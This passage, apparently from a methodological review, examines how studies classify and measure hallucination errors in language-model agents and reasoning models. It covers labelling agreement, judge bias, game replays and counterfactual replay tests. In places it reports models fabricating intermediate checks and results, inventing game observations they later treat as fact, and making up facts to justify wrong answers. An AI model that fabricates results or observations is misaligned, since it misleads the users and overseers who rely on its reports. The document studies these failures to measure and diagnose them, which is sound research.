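An error can also belong to several types. Sun and colleagues let their judge, a language model, give a plan as many labels as it needed. When Qwen3-VL-30B had to write complete plans, 89.3% of the plans failed and 32.8% contained a hallucination. If only failed plans received labels, each had about 1.9 on average, and there are three ways to state the result:

- Hallucination occurred in 33% of all plans.
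- It occurred in 37% of failed plans.
- It made up 20% of all error labels.

If each failed plan could have only one label, the share classed as hallucination could have been anywhere from zero to 37%, depending on which label took priority when a plan had several faults. Allowing several labels preserves more information, as long as the study states the denominator for its percentages.

### Measuring agreement

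A script applies the same rule every time, but it can use only what the simulator records. People can follow an argument, but they are slow. For GRACE, five people labelled 2,044 steps, while three language models labelled more than 640,000.

When people or models apply the labels, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

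κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of errors on which they agree. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what they would reach if each used the labels as often as they actually did, but at random. Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 errors:

| | Ben: hallucination | Ben: something else |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: hallucination | 5 | 5 |
| Anna: something else | 5 | 85 |

Anna and Ben agree on 90 of the 100 errors. Each uses the label "hallucination" 10 times, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Both would report that 10% of the errors were hallucinations, although they agree on only five of the 15 errors that either of them labeled that way.

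A low kappa can mean that the rules are vague, that the record doesn't contain enough information to choose a label, or that one of the labellers is careless. Kappa also tends to be lower for a rare category, even if the labellers disagree on the same number of errors. The best way to find the cause is to read the disagreements. If most of them are between hallucinations and stale references, the rule that separates the two needs rewriting. If new rules don't help, the researchers should merge the two types or report a range.

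In GRACE, pairs of trained people reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was supported and 0.75 on the type of error. If about 40% of the steps were unsupported, a kappa of 0.82 means the pairs agreed on roughly 91% of steps. This is a strong result, given that Pham and colleagues deliberately chose solutions on which the language models disagreed.

All three language models agreed on whether a step was supported 79.2% of the time, and on the type of error 62.1% of the time. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the kappas. Related models can also make the same mistake, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Two of the three were Qwen models, and one of those had written the descriptions behind the categories.

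### How an unreliable judge changes the share

A judge that is right most of the time can still badly overstate a rare type of error. Let π be the true share of hallucinations among the errors, s the share of hallucinations that the judge recognizes, and f the share of other errors that it correctly labels as something else. The measured share is

m = sπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)

If 10% of errors are hallucinations and the judge is right about 90% of each kind, it reports 0.09 + 0.09 = 18%. Half of its "hallucinations" are something else. A researcher who knows s and f can recover the true share:

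π = (m + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

To estimate s and f, people need to label a random sample of the same errors. The sample has to include errors the judge didn't label as hallucinations, because any hallucinations the judge missed are among them.

Judges also change their labels when the prompt changes. Pham and colleagues compared models' labels with the human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a judge misses errors or raises false alarms. Gemma 4 31B scored 77.5 at finding unsupported steps when its prompt included the error categories, but 68.8 without them.

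Showing Gemma one step at a time, instead of the whole solution, raised its score for naming the type of evidence error from 58.9 to 70.2 but lowered its score for inference errors from 58.1 to 48.7. Two studies could therefore use the same judge on the same errors and report different shares of each error type. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 for finding unsupported steps and 72.1 for naming the type. This set was deliberately difficult, so the model would probably do better on ordinary steps.

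### Replaying the game to classify errors

For one kind of error, a program can do the labelling without a judge. Cui and colleagues replay each agent's run in the original game and keep track of where everything is. When the agent tries to use something that isn't available, the program applies these rules:

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The thing is not in the game, and no earlier message mentioned it | The agent tries to take a teapot, but the game has no teapot |
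| Stale reference | An earlier message mentioned the thing, but it no longer exists | The agent tries to cook an egg that it has already eaten |
| Scope violation | The thing is in a place that the agent has visited and left, and the agent isn't carrying it | From the coffee machine, the agent tries to take a mug that it left on countertop 2 |

Anyone who replays the run will get the same labels, but the rules leave gaps. In the running example, the agent tries to use a sink while standing at countertop 2. None of the three rules, taken literally, covers this error, because the sink exists and the agent has never been there. The rules also wouldn't apply if the agent made up a second mug and the game happened to have one in an unopened cabinet. The replay wouldn't count the mug as a hallucination, even though the agent had no evidence for it.

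The stale-reference rule is also narrower than the usual meaning of the term. It covers things that no longer exist, but not a mug that has moved from the countertop to the agent's hand. It doesn't cover the false belief that a mug is clean either, because the mug exists.

Replaying the action doesn't show what the agent believed either. An agent that tries to wash a mug from the countertop may think it is at the sink, or it may think washing works from anywhere. Asking "Where is the agent?" would help show whether it misread its location or didn't know the rule.

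A second program detects failed commands that the agent keeps repeating. Cui and colleagues publish one combined count of these repeats and the three kinds of bad reference. The table shows the average count per game for some of the models, with their overall scores out of 100.

| Model | Combined failures per game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.5 | 63.9 |
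| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 | 61.3 |
| o3, medium effort | 9.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 132.6 | 35.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.6 | 15.5 |

The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, played only the 54 games written for human players, which are the hardest. They averaged 7.1 and 8.2 failures in the first 100 steps, compared with 7.7 to 11.6 for the ten models with the highest overall scores.

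Better players generally make fewer of these errors, but Llama 4 Maverick made few and still played badly. Gemma 4 31B averaged more than 100 failures in games limited to 100 steps, so some steps must have counted more than once, and the counts can't be read as shares of steps. The counts also combine repeated commands with bad references, so they don't show how many failures were hallucinations.

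Some evidence suggests that repeated failed commands matter more than bad references. Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100 in the hardest games. The models that had repeated failed commands most often in the other games gained least from the extra steps (a rank correlation of −0.82). The correlation for bad references was only −0.39, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with seven models.

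### The same errors under different definitions

Suppose a researcher examines 100 errors by a household agent. Ten concern objects that never existed, 25 concern stale information, 15 concern real objects that are out of reach, and the other 50 are something else, such as poor planning. The share of hallucinations depends on the definition:

| Definition | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the TALES replay | Things that never existed | 10% |
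| Evidence errors in GRACE | Any claim that the evidence doesn't support | 50% |
| Hallucinated actions in MIRAGE-Bench | Anything unfaithful to the instructions, the history or the current observation | At least 50% |

The last figure could exceed 50% because some of the other errors may violate the task's instructions. These definitions are all valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to stop an agent from inventing objects needs the 10% figure. The 50% figure is more useful for deciding whether to give the agent an up-to-date list of where everything is, because the list could help with all three kinds of error.

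Probes can narrow the range. Suppose the researcher asks where the object is in each of the 15 out-of-reach cases, and the model answers correctly in nine. In those nine, the model was right that the object was elsewhere and wrong only about what its command could do. If the other six answers and all 25 stale cases reflect false beliefs about the room, then 41% of the errors (10 + 25 + 6) involve such a belief.

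The most useful facts to publish about each error are therefore whether the object existed, whether the agent had seen it, whether it was within reach, and how the model answered the probe. Readers can then apply their own definition of hallucination.

Even a single study can use two definitions. When Cui and colleagues hand-labelled 28 games played by older Claude models, they defined what is commonly called hallucination as trying to use something the game hadn't mentioned. But in their example, a model in the kitchen tries to take a red wire it saw earlier in the workshop, which the replay would label a scope violation.

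| Model | All reasoning failures per game | Hallucinations per game | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 5.71 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 10.86 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.86 | 0.86 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.14 | 2.86 | 7% |

With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about half as many errors but the same number of hallucinations, so hallucinations rose from 9% to 18% of its errors. Each row covers only seven games, and both percentages are based on seven hallucinations each.

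### Where hallucination is the largest class

Published shares range from zero to more than three-quarters. They don't all have the same denominator, so the table lists what each percentage refers to.

| Study and task | Models | Who labelled | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATQuest, logic puzzles | Three reasoning models from 2025 | Language model, with some human checks | Fabricated checks or invented shortcuts | 45–79% of all responses |
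| GRACE, multi-hop questions | Ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3 Flash | People | Claims that no passage supports | 46% of unsupported steps |
| Agent Planning Benchmark, complete plans | 12 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | Fabricated facts or results | 3–33% of all plans |
| TALES, games labelled by hand | Claude models from 2024 and 2025 | Researchers | Things not mentioned by the game | 7–18% of reasoning failures |
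| Agent Planning Benchmark, next steps | The same 12 models | Language model | Fabricated facts or results | 0–3% of all decisions |

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures. Its puzzles consist of logical conditions called clauses, which can each be satisfied by setting certain variables to true or false. The researchers audited 80 responses from each of three models, 20 for each kind of puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the failures, and a person checked 10% of the cases. The table shows how often a response contained "fabricated execution", in which the model makes up intermediate results or checks.

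| Task | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy every clause | 10% | 60% | 65% |
| Satisfy as many clauses as possible | 45% | 25% | 75% |
| Find a minimal set of clauses to remove so that the rest can be satisfied | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Find a minimal set of clauses that contradict one another | 50% | 100% | 70% |

Fabricated execution was the most common error in every cell except one, where it tied with ordinary logic errors at 45%. But one example in its definition is stating that a clause is satisfied when it isn't, and a model that made a mistake while checking the clause would write the same thing. To separate the two, the judge had to decide whether the model had made a "mostly honest" attempt, which is hard to determine from text. Zhao and colleagues give no agreement figure for these labels.

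Their other category of hallucination, invented shortcuts, covers made-up logical rules and is easier to distinguish from a slip. If only invented shortcuts count as hallucinations, the shares fall from 45%, 71% and 79% of responses to about 3%, 1% and 18%.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that failures shift towards hallucination as puzzles get harder. For o3-mini, the hallucination rate rose from 10.3% on the easiest third or so of puzzles to 69.2% on the hardest. However, these are percentages of all responses, including correct ones. Since models fail more often on harder puzzles, the rate would rise even if the mix of errors stayed the same.

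In GRACE, the type of error seems to depend almost entirely on the task. In the initial descriptions, at least 97% of the errors on each multi-hop set concerned evidence, and at least 98% of those on each logic exam concerned inference. A difference in this direction makes sense, because multi-hop questions require the model to find facts in long passages, whereas the exam questions give it a short argument to analyse.

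The split is probably less clean than these figures suggest. Pham and colleagues classed the clusters "Invalid Logical Leaps" and "Unsubstantiated Deduction" as evidence errors, but going by their names, they could equally be inference errors. Moving them would lower the evidence share on the multi-hop questions from about 97% to about 86%. When Gemma wrote the descriptions, a quarter of the clustered errors on the logic exams fell into "False Negative Context Claim" and "Direct Contextual Contradiction". The researchers classed these as inference errors, although they sound like evidence errors. The later labels can't resolve this, because the people and models who assigned them could choose only from the four categories for that kind of question.

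Evidence errors aren't all hallucinations in the narrow sense either. Among the multi-hop errors that people labelled, unsupported claims were the largest group, at 46.2%. In Qwen's initial descriptions, confusion was the largest, at 47.2%, and unsupported claims made up 39.5%. The two sets contain different steps, so the difference may not be due to the labellers, but it isn't safe to call either type the most common.

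Hallucination was never the most common type of error in Agent Planning Benchmark. When the 12 models had to write a complete plan, the most common error for 11 of them was violating a constraint, such as an instruction in the prompt. When they had to choose only the next step or steps, the most common error for all 12 was faulty logic. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-VL-30B was 32.8% on complete plans but 1.3% on next steps.

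A likely reason is that a model writing a complete plan has to anticipate tool results it doesn't have yet, and Sun and colleagues count made-up intermediate results as hallucinations. A model choosing the next step already has the earlier results. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the missing tool results may not explain the whole gap.

Studies therefore tend to find the most hallucination when a model has to produce many intermediate results without feedback and false ones are counted as hallucinations. They tend to find less when the environment reports what happened after each step. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that 73–85% of the most accurate systems' wrong actions came after correct answers to every factual probe, since those systems were choosing a single action from a complete record.

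Feedback from the game helps only if the model stops to receive it after each command. Cui and colleagues found that some recent Claude models often didn't stop when playing in plain text. They continued the game themselves, making up observations that they later treated as fact. This happened in 478 of 1,100 responses from Claude Opus 4.8. Its average score on the same games was 5.3% in plain text and 38.9% when it had to submit each command through a tool. Claude Opus 5.5 can play in plain text without the tool.

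## Tracing a wrong decision back to a false statement

Suppose the agent fails the mug task, and its record contains three false statements. Early on, it writes that cabinet 3 contains a spoon, although it hasn't opened it. Then it writes that the mug is on countertop 1, finds nothing there, and picks the mug up from countertop 2. Finally, after the failed washing command, it writes that the mug is clean, then carries it to the coffee machine.

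The statement about the spoon is harmless because nothing in the task depends on it. The agent corrected its mistake about the countertop. Only the third statement could have caused the failure, and it follows from an earlier error, the misreading of "Nothing happens." But the agent may have already decided to go to the coffee machine and written "clean" to justify that decision.

Runs can succeed despite errors like these. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 2,790 runs of agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They marked each part of a run that introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement affecting the path to the answer. They didn't count mistakes the agent recovered from, yet 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one error. Gaps in the evidence were the most common type, but runs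 with them failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as missed checks.

### Would the answer be right if the statement were true?

One way to connect a false statement to a wrong answer is to check whether the answer would be right if the statement were true. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, did this with reasoning models of that time on graph colouring problems. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs of them. The models had to give each of eight points one of four colours so that no edge joined two points of the same colour, or say that this was impossible.

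The prompt listed every edge, so if a model's reasoning included any other edge, the model had invented it. In a second wording of the same problems, the points were people, the edges were friendships, and nobody wanted to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. Each model attempted all 500 graphs, 306 of which were colourable, five times in each wording.

For nearly all the models, the most common mistake was answering "impossible" when a valid colouring existed. Invented edges would produce this kind of mistake, since each edge rules out some colourings. Heyman and Zylberberg used programs to search the models' reasoning for invented edges and checked the apparent cases by hand. For models that hide their reasoning, they searched the explanations that came with the answers. They then worked out whether adding the invented edges would have made each graph impossible to colour.

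| Model | Wording | Wrong "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematical | 39 | 33 (85%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Friends | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta, low effort | Mathematical | 143 | 17 (12%) |

Invented edges could therefore explain most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong "impossible" answers but few of Grok's. The search probably missed some invented edges, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

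Many other responses contained an invented edge but didn't wrongly conclude that the graph was impossible to colour. In some, the graph really was impossible. In others, a valid colouring remained even with the extra edge, or the model noticed its mistake and corrected it. Heyman and Zylberberg saw a considerable number of these corrections but didn't count them.

An invented edge can also pass the test without having caused the wrong answer. When a graph has many edges, adding almost any other edge may make it impossible to colour, so some invented edges will pass by chance. A researcher could estimate how often this happens by adding randomly chosen missing edges to the same graphs and counting how many pass. A model could also reach the wrong answer in some other way and then invent an edge to justify it. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore describe a passed test as evidence of a cause, but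 not proof.

The same test works for an agent if the researcher recalculates the gold set as though the false statement were true. Carrying the mug to the coffee machine would be right if the mug were clean, so the false statement that it's clean could have caused the action. The false statement that cabinet 3 contains a spoon can't explain the action, because carrying a dirty mug to the coffee machine would still be wrong if the spoon were there.

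### Changing the problem to test the cause

The models most often invented edges between the last points in the list, especially between points 6 and 7. In the wording about friendships, the most common invention was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people.

Heyman and Zylberberg used this pattern to test the cause without relying on the written reasoning. They generated two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, each with 20 to 23 edges. The first set was otherwise random. In the second, no graph contained the edge between 6 and 7, but adding it would have made any of them impossible to colour. If invented edges cause wrong answers, models should answer less accurately on the second set.

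For almost every model and wording, the error rate rose from the original problems to the first new set, and again to the second, though the pattern was less clear for models that made few errors. This increase is stronger evidence than the search through the reasoning. If models invented edges only to justify answers they had already reached, the error rate wouldn't depend on whether the edge between 6 and 7 was critical.

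The second set may also have been harder for another reason. In those graphs, every valid colouring gives points 6 and 7 the same colour, so a model that starts by giving them different colours has to backtrack. However, every graph in the first set also has at least one pair like this. In a separate experiment with o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, Heyman and Zylberberg compared graphs with the same number of edges. The models tended to make fewer errors on graphs where colouring the points one by one, without backtracking, was less likely to work.

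Renumbering the points would be a more direct check. If the critical pair became 0 and 1 instead of 6 and 7, the graph would be just as hard to colour, but the models would be less likely to invent the edge that matters. A drop in errors would then be difficult to explain except by the models inventing that edge less often.

The same error appeared on larger problems with 12 points and six colours, which Heyman and Zylberberg gave to o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta, both at high effort. The edge the models most often invented was again the one between the last two points. If that edge had existed, most of the wrong "impossible" answers would have been right. The exception was Grok with the mathematical wording, where 9 of 24 would have been right.

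### A replay test

For an agent in a simulator, a researcher can go back to the false statement, correct it and see whether the outcome changes. This goes further than supplying correct facts at a single step, because it follows the run to its end. For the mug task, the test has four steps:

1. Cut the record just after "The mug is now clean", before the agent's next action, and restore the simulator to its state at that moment.
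2. Make two copies. Leave the false statement in one, and replace it in the other with a true statement of similar length, such as "The mug is still dirty". Change nothing else.
3. Have the model continue from each copy many times, with the same settings.
4. Compare how often the two groups complete the task.

The table shows three possible outcomes with 50 continuations in each group. All the numbers are invented.

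| Case | Successes with the correction | Successes without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | The false statement causes most of the failures |
| B | 40 of 50 | 38 of 50 | The original failure was mostly bad luck |
| C | 12 of 50 | 10 of 50 | Something else usually prevents success |

Without the second group, cases A and B would look identical, because in both the agent failed, the researcher corrected the statement, and the agent then succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts. But in case B the agent also succeeded almost as often with the false statement still in place, so the correction did little or nothing. In case C, the agent may not know that the sink cleans mugs. If so, telling it that the mug is dirty won't help much.

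If f₀ is the failure rate without the correction and f₁ the rate with it, the share of failures that depend on the statement is roughly

(f₀ − f₁) / f₀

In case A, this is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%. The difference of 60 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points. In case B, the margin is also about 16 points but the difference is only 4, so 50 continuations are too few to show whether the correction has a small effect.

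Correcting a false statement can also remind the agent of something it overlooked. For example, "The mug is still dirty" may remind it that the task calls for a clean mug. The researcher can check for this by adding a third group in which the statement is deleted. If deleting it helps as much as correcting it, the false statement probably caused the wrong decision. If only the correction helps, the agent may have needed the reminder, or it may have misread the failure message again.

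If the corrected agent soon writes again that the mug is clean, the cause lies earlier. The researcher can then repeat the test one step earlier, replacing "Nothing happens." with a message saying the agent must be at the sink. The false statement may also appear in several places, such as the agent's reasoning and a later summary. Correcting only one copy might change nothing because the agent still relies on the other, so the researcher should correct them all together.

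The test works only if the researcher can restore the situation exactly, which rules out most live websites. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning. With those models, the researcher can edit only the visible record, and the false belief may remain in the hidden reasoning.

### Errors inserted on purpose

A researcher who inserts an error knows where it is and has a matching record without it. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 1,400 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems for *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, and 900 of the solutions had an error at a known step. Some errors made a result one too high, and others made it ten times too large. The later steps carried the wrong value forward.

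In one experiment, models continued a partial solution either with or without an inserted error. Without the error, four small models gave the right final answer 23–31% of the time. The error lowered their accuracy by 4–8 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers that followed it would have occurred anyway. If accuracy falls from 27% to 21%, for example, the failure rate rises from 73% to 79%, and the error accounts for only about 6 of every 79 failures. But a person reading one of those 79 solutions would probably blame the error, because it is obvious and comes before the wrong answer.

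Goel and colleagues also tried to repair solutions as the model worked. Whenever a classifier trained on the model's internal activations detected an error, the model rewrote the previous step. This corrected some wrong answers but made almost as many right answers wrong. Testing the repair only on failed solutions would have hidden that harm. The repair is also a weaker test than a replay because the rewritten step could itself be wrong.

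The classifiers were nearly perfect at detecting that a solution contained an inserted error, but no better than chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong. Finding a false statement and showing that it affects the answer are separate problems, even with access to the model's internals. The models' text didn't help either, because none of the 258 solutions checked for each of the four models contained any sign of doubt.

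### Finding the first decisive error

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tested whether a language model can find the decisive step by reading the record.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would turn a wrong final answer into a right one. Annotators identified this step by reading the records with the help of model-written solutions, so the labels are judgements about what a replay with that step corrected would show. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators chose the same step 77.9% of the time.

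The definition also assumes that correcting a step either fixes the answer or doesn't, but an agent may succeed in some continuations and fail in others. If two independent errors would each make the answer wrong, correcting only one leaves it wrong, so neither counts as responsible.

AgentHallu contains 693 runs, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. It sorts errors into five categories and 14 sub-categories, and it calls every plausible but wrong final answer a hallucination, whatever the cause. When models read the whole run at once, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at finding the responsible step, with an accuracy of 41.1% compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read the run one step at a time, but this took more than three times as many tokens. Tool-use errors were the hardest to find, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% accuracy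 on them.

The models would probably do better on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed many of the easy cases. They left out every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about the outcome and the responsible step. Longer runs are also harder. GPT-5's accuracy was 40.3% on runs of up to five steps and 23.9% on runs of at least 11.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied 170 failed runs and looked for the decisive failure in each, meaning the first one from which the agent didn't recover. Their annotators first marked every failure, including those the agent later overcame. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system for web and file tasks. Since each run has only one decisive failure, about 85% of these were not decisive.

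In one of these runs, annotators for an earlier dataset blamed the outcome on a failure that the agent had overcome by switching from its web browser to its file reader. The agent didn't recover from a later error, when it made up a file or its location. But a single record isn't enough to establish that this error was unrecoverable. If the run were replayed from that point, the agent might usually recover.

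AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues built, writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the record so far. For example, if a shopping agent reports 11 T-shirt options, a program counts the options in the data the agent received. A language model then uses the failed checks and a list of questions about error types to choose the decisive step. The table compares the model's accuracy without this help to its accuracy with the version of AgentRx that did best on each group of runs.

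| Runs | Median length | Model alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Runs from earlier datasets | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |

Scores on cloud incidents are high partly because the incidents are short, and a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. Choosing the best version after seeing the results also slightly overstates the gains a user should expect.

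One of AgentRx's mistakes resembles the mug example. An agent planned its next steps on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. The tool instead attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51. A visible problem late in a run can make it easy to miss the false assumption that led to it.

Barke and colleagues also report that hallucination, meaning invented or improperly altered information, was the decisive failure in 3–18% of runs, depending on the kind of task. Misinterpreting a tool's output was decisive in 21–34%.

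Wang and colleagues divided their research runs into spans, each covering one small goal such as checking a source. They made a test from 1,000 of the runs, with about 12 spans each, and asked models to find the spans with errors. Their method, DRIFT, has a model list the agent's claims, note where the agent first relies on each one, and check whether the evidence in the record supports it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, DRIFT raised the F1 score for finding error spans from 21.9 to 54.9. Accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 11.3% to 24.1%, the best result for any model and method. No combination of model and method exceeded 12% on the 400 hardest runs. Models can often recognise that part of a run is unreliable but can't tell where the first error occurred.

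These scores are too low to trust a model's choice of a single step. It is more practical to have the model shortlist several suspicious steps, then use probes to check which ones involve a false belief, and replay the run from those.

### How models respond to an earlier false statement

In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described a pattern they called snowballing. Language models of the time often answered a yes-or-no question immediately, got it wrong, and then made up facts to support the answer. When asked about those facts separately, the models could often recognise them as false. The made-up facts resulted from the wrong answer, so correcting them alone wouldn't have prevented it.

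*PHRBENCH* (2026) measures how models respond when the prompt contains a false statement. Its 460 questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The researchers added either true or false context to each one and tested 18 models, with ten replies per prompt. On average, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with false context than with true context. The true context may have helped the models, so the drop could overstate the harm from the false context.

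The study concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable, but this depends on how one measures the loss. Accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.6% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from 52.2% to 44.2% for the largest. The largest model's drop was twice as big in percentage points because it started with more right answers, but both models lost about 15–16% of their right answers.

The researchers also sorted the replies by whether the model accepted the false statement, worked around it, or identified and corrected it. The table shows the results for three of the models.

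| Model | Accepted | Worked around | Corrected | Right answers with false context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 55.2% | 3.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33.2% | 27.7% | 39.1% | 47.4% |

*PHRBENCH* counts a recovery as successful only if the model corrects the false statement and also answers correctly. For 11 of the 18 models, this happened in fewer than 10% of replies. The highest rate was 24.9%, for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

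This is a strict standard. GPT-5.2 corrected the false statement in only 3.7% of its replies but answered correctly in 44.7%, so at least 41% of its replies were right without a stated correction. Its replies averaged 45 tokens, which left little room to explain a correction even if the model had made one silently. Working around a false statement can be enough for a single question, but it is riskier for an agent because the statement stays in the record and may mislead the agent later.

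### Chains of errors in longer runs

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that agents made and then built on. They tested six research agents on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions chosen because they tend to produce hallucinations. For the five agents whose plans were visible, 10–15% of claims had no support in the retrieved sources, but only 0.2–1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. Most made-up claims therefore don't seem to have led directly to a bad plan, though they could still end up in the final report.

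Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which one error leads to others. They linked a later error to an earlier one if the earlier claim logically implied the later one, or if a planned action relied on the earlier claim. For the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run.

That figure is less striking than it seems, because early errors have more later steps to influence. If two linked errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third with probability

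1 − (2/3)² = 5/9

or about 56%. The links don't show causation either. Two claims can agree because the agent misread the same web page twice, in which case correcting the first wouldn't prevent the second. Nor does the benchmark count how often an agent notices an error and abandons it, so it is more informative about spread than about recovery.

*Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent whose design made recovery especially difficult. The agent, also called Sensi, plays pixel-art puzzle games without knowing the rules. In the second version, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares successive images and describes what changed, and the agent uses these descriptions to work out the rules. A separate call to the model scores the agent's understanding of each topic out of 10. If the score is 8 or higher, the agent stores its conclusions as "facts" and moves on to the next topic.

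The descriptions were often wrong. The player might move left while the description said an object had moved right. The agent built consistent rules from these mistakes, and the judge scored them highly because it checked whether they agreed with one another, not whether they matched the game. The false rules then became part of the input for the next topic. The agent finished its course of study in about 32 actions without winning any levels.

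The first version had won two levels, but it used a different model and a simpler design, so comparing the two versions doesn't show what went wrong. Both the image descriptions and the judge contributed to the failure, because the agent treated misreadings as facts once the judge had approved them. Arjmandi blames only the image descriptions and considers the rest of the design sound.

Arjmandi doesn't report the obvious test, a run with corrected descriptions. The game supplies each image as a grid of numbers, so a program could work out which way the player moved. It could also supply the correct answer to a probe such as "Which way did the player move?" and catch a misreading before the agent stored it as a fact. If the agent still won no levels with accurate descriptions, the misreadings would not be the whole explanation.
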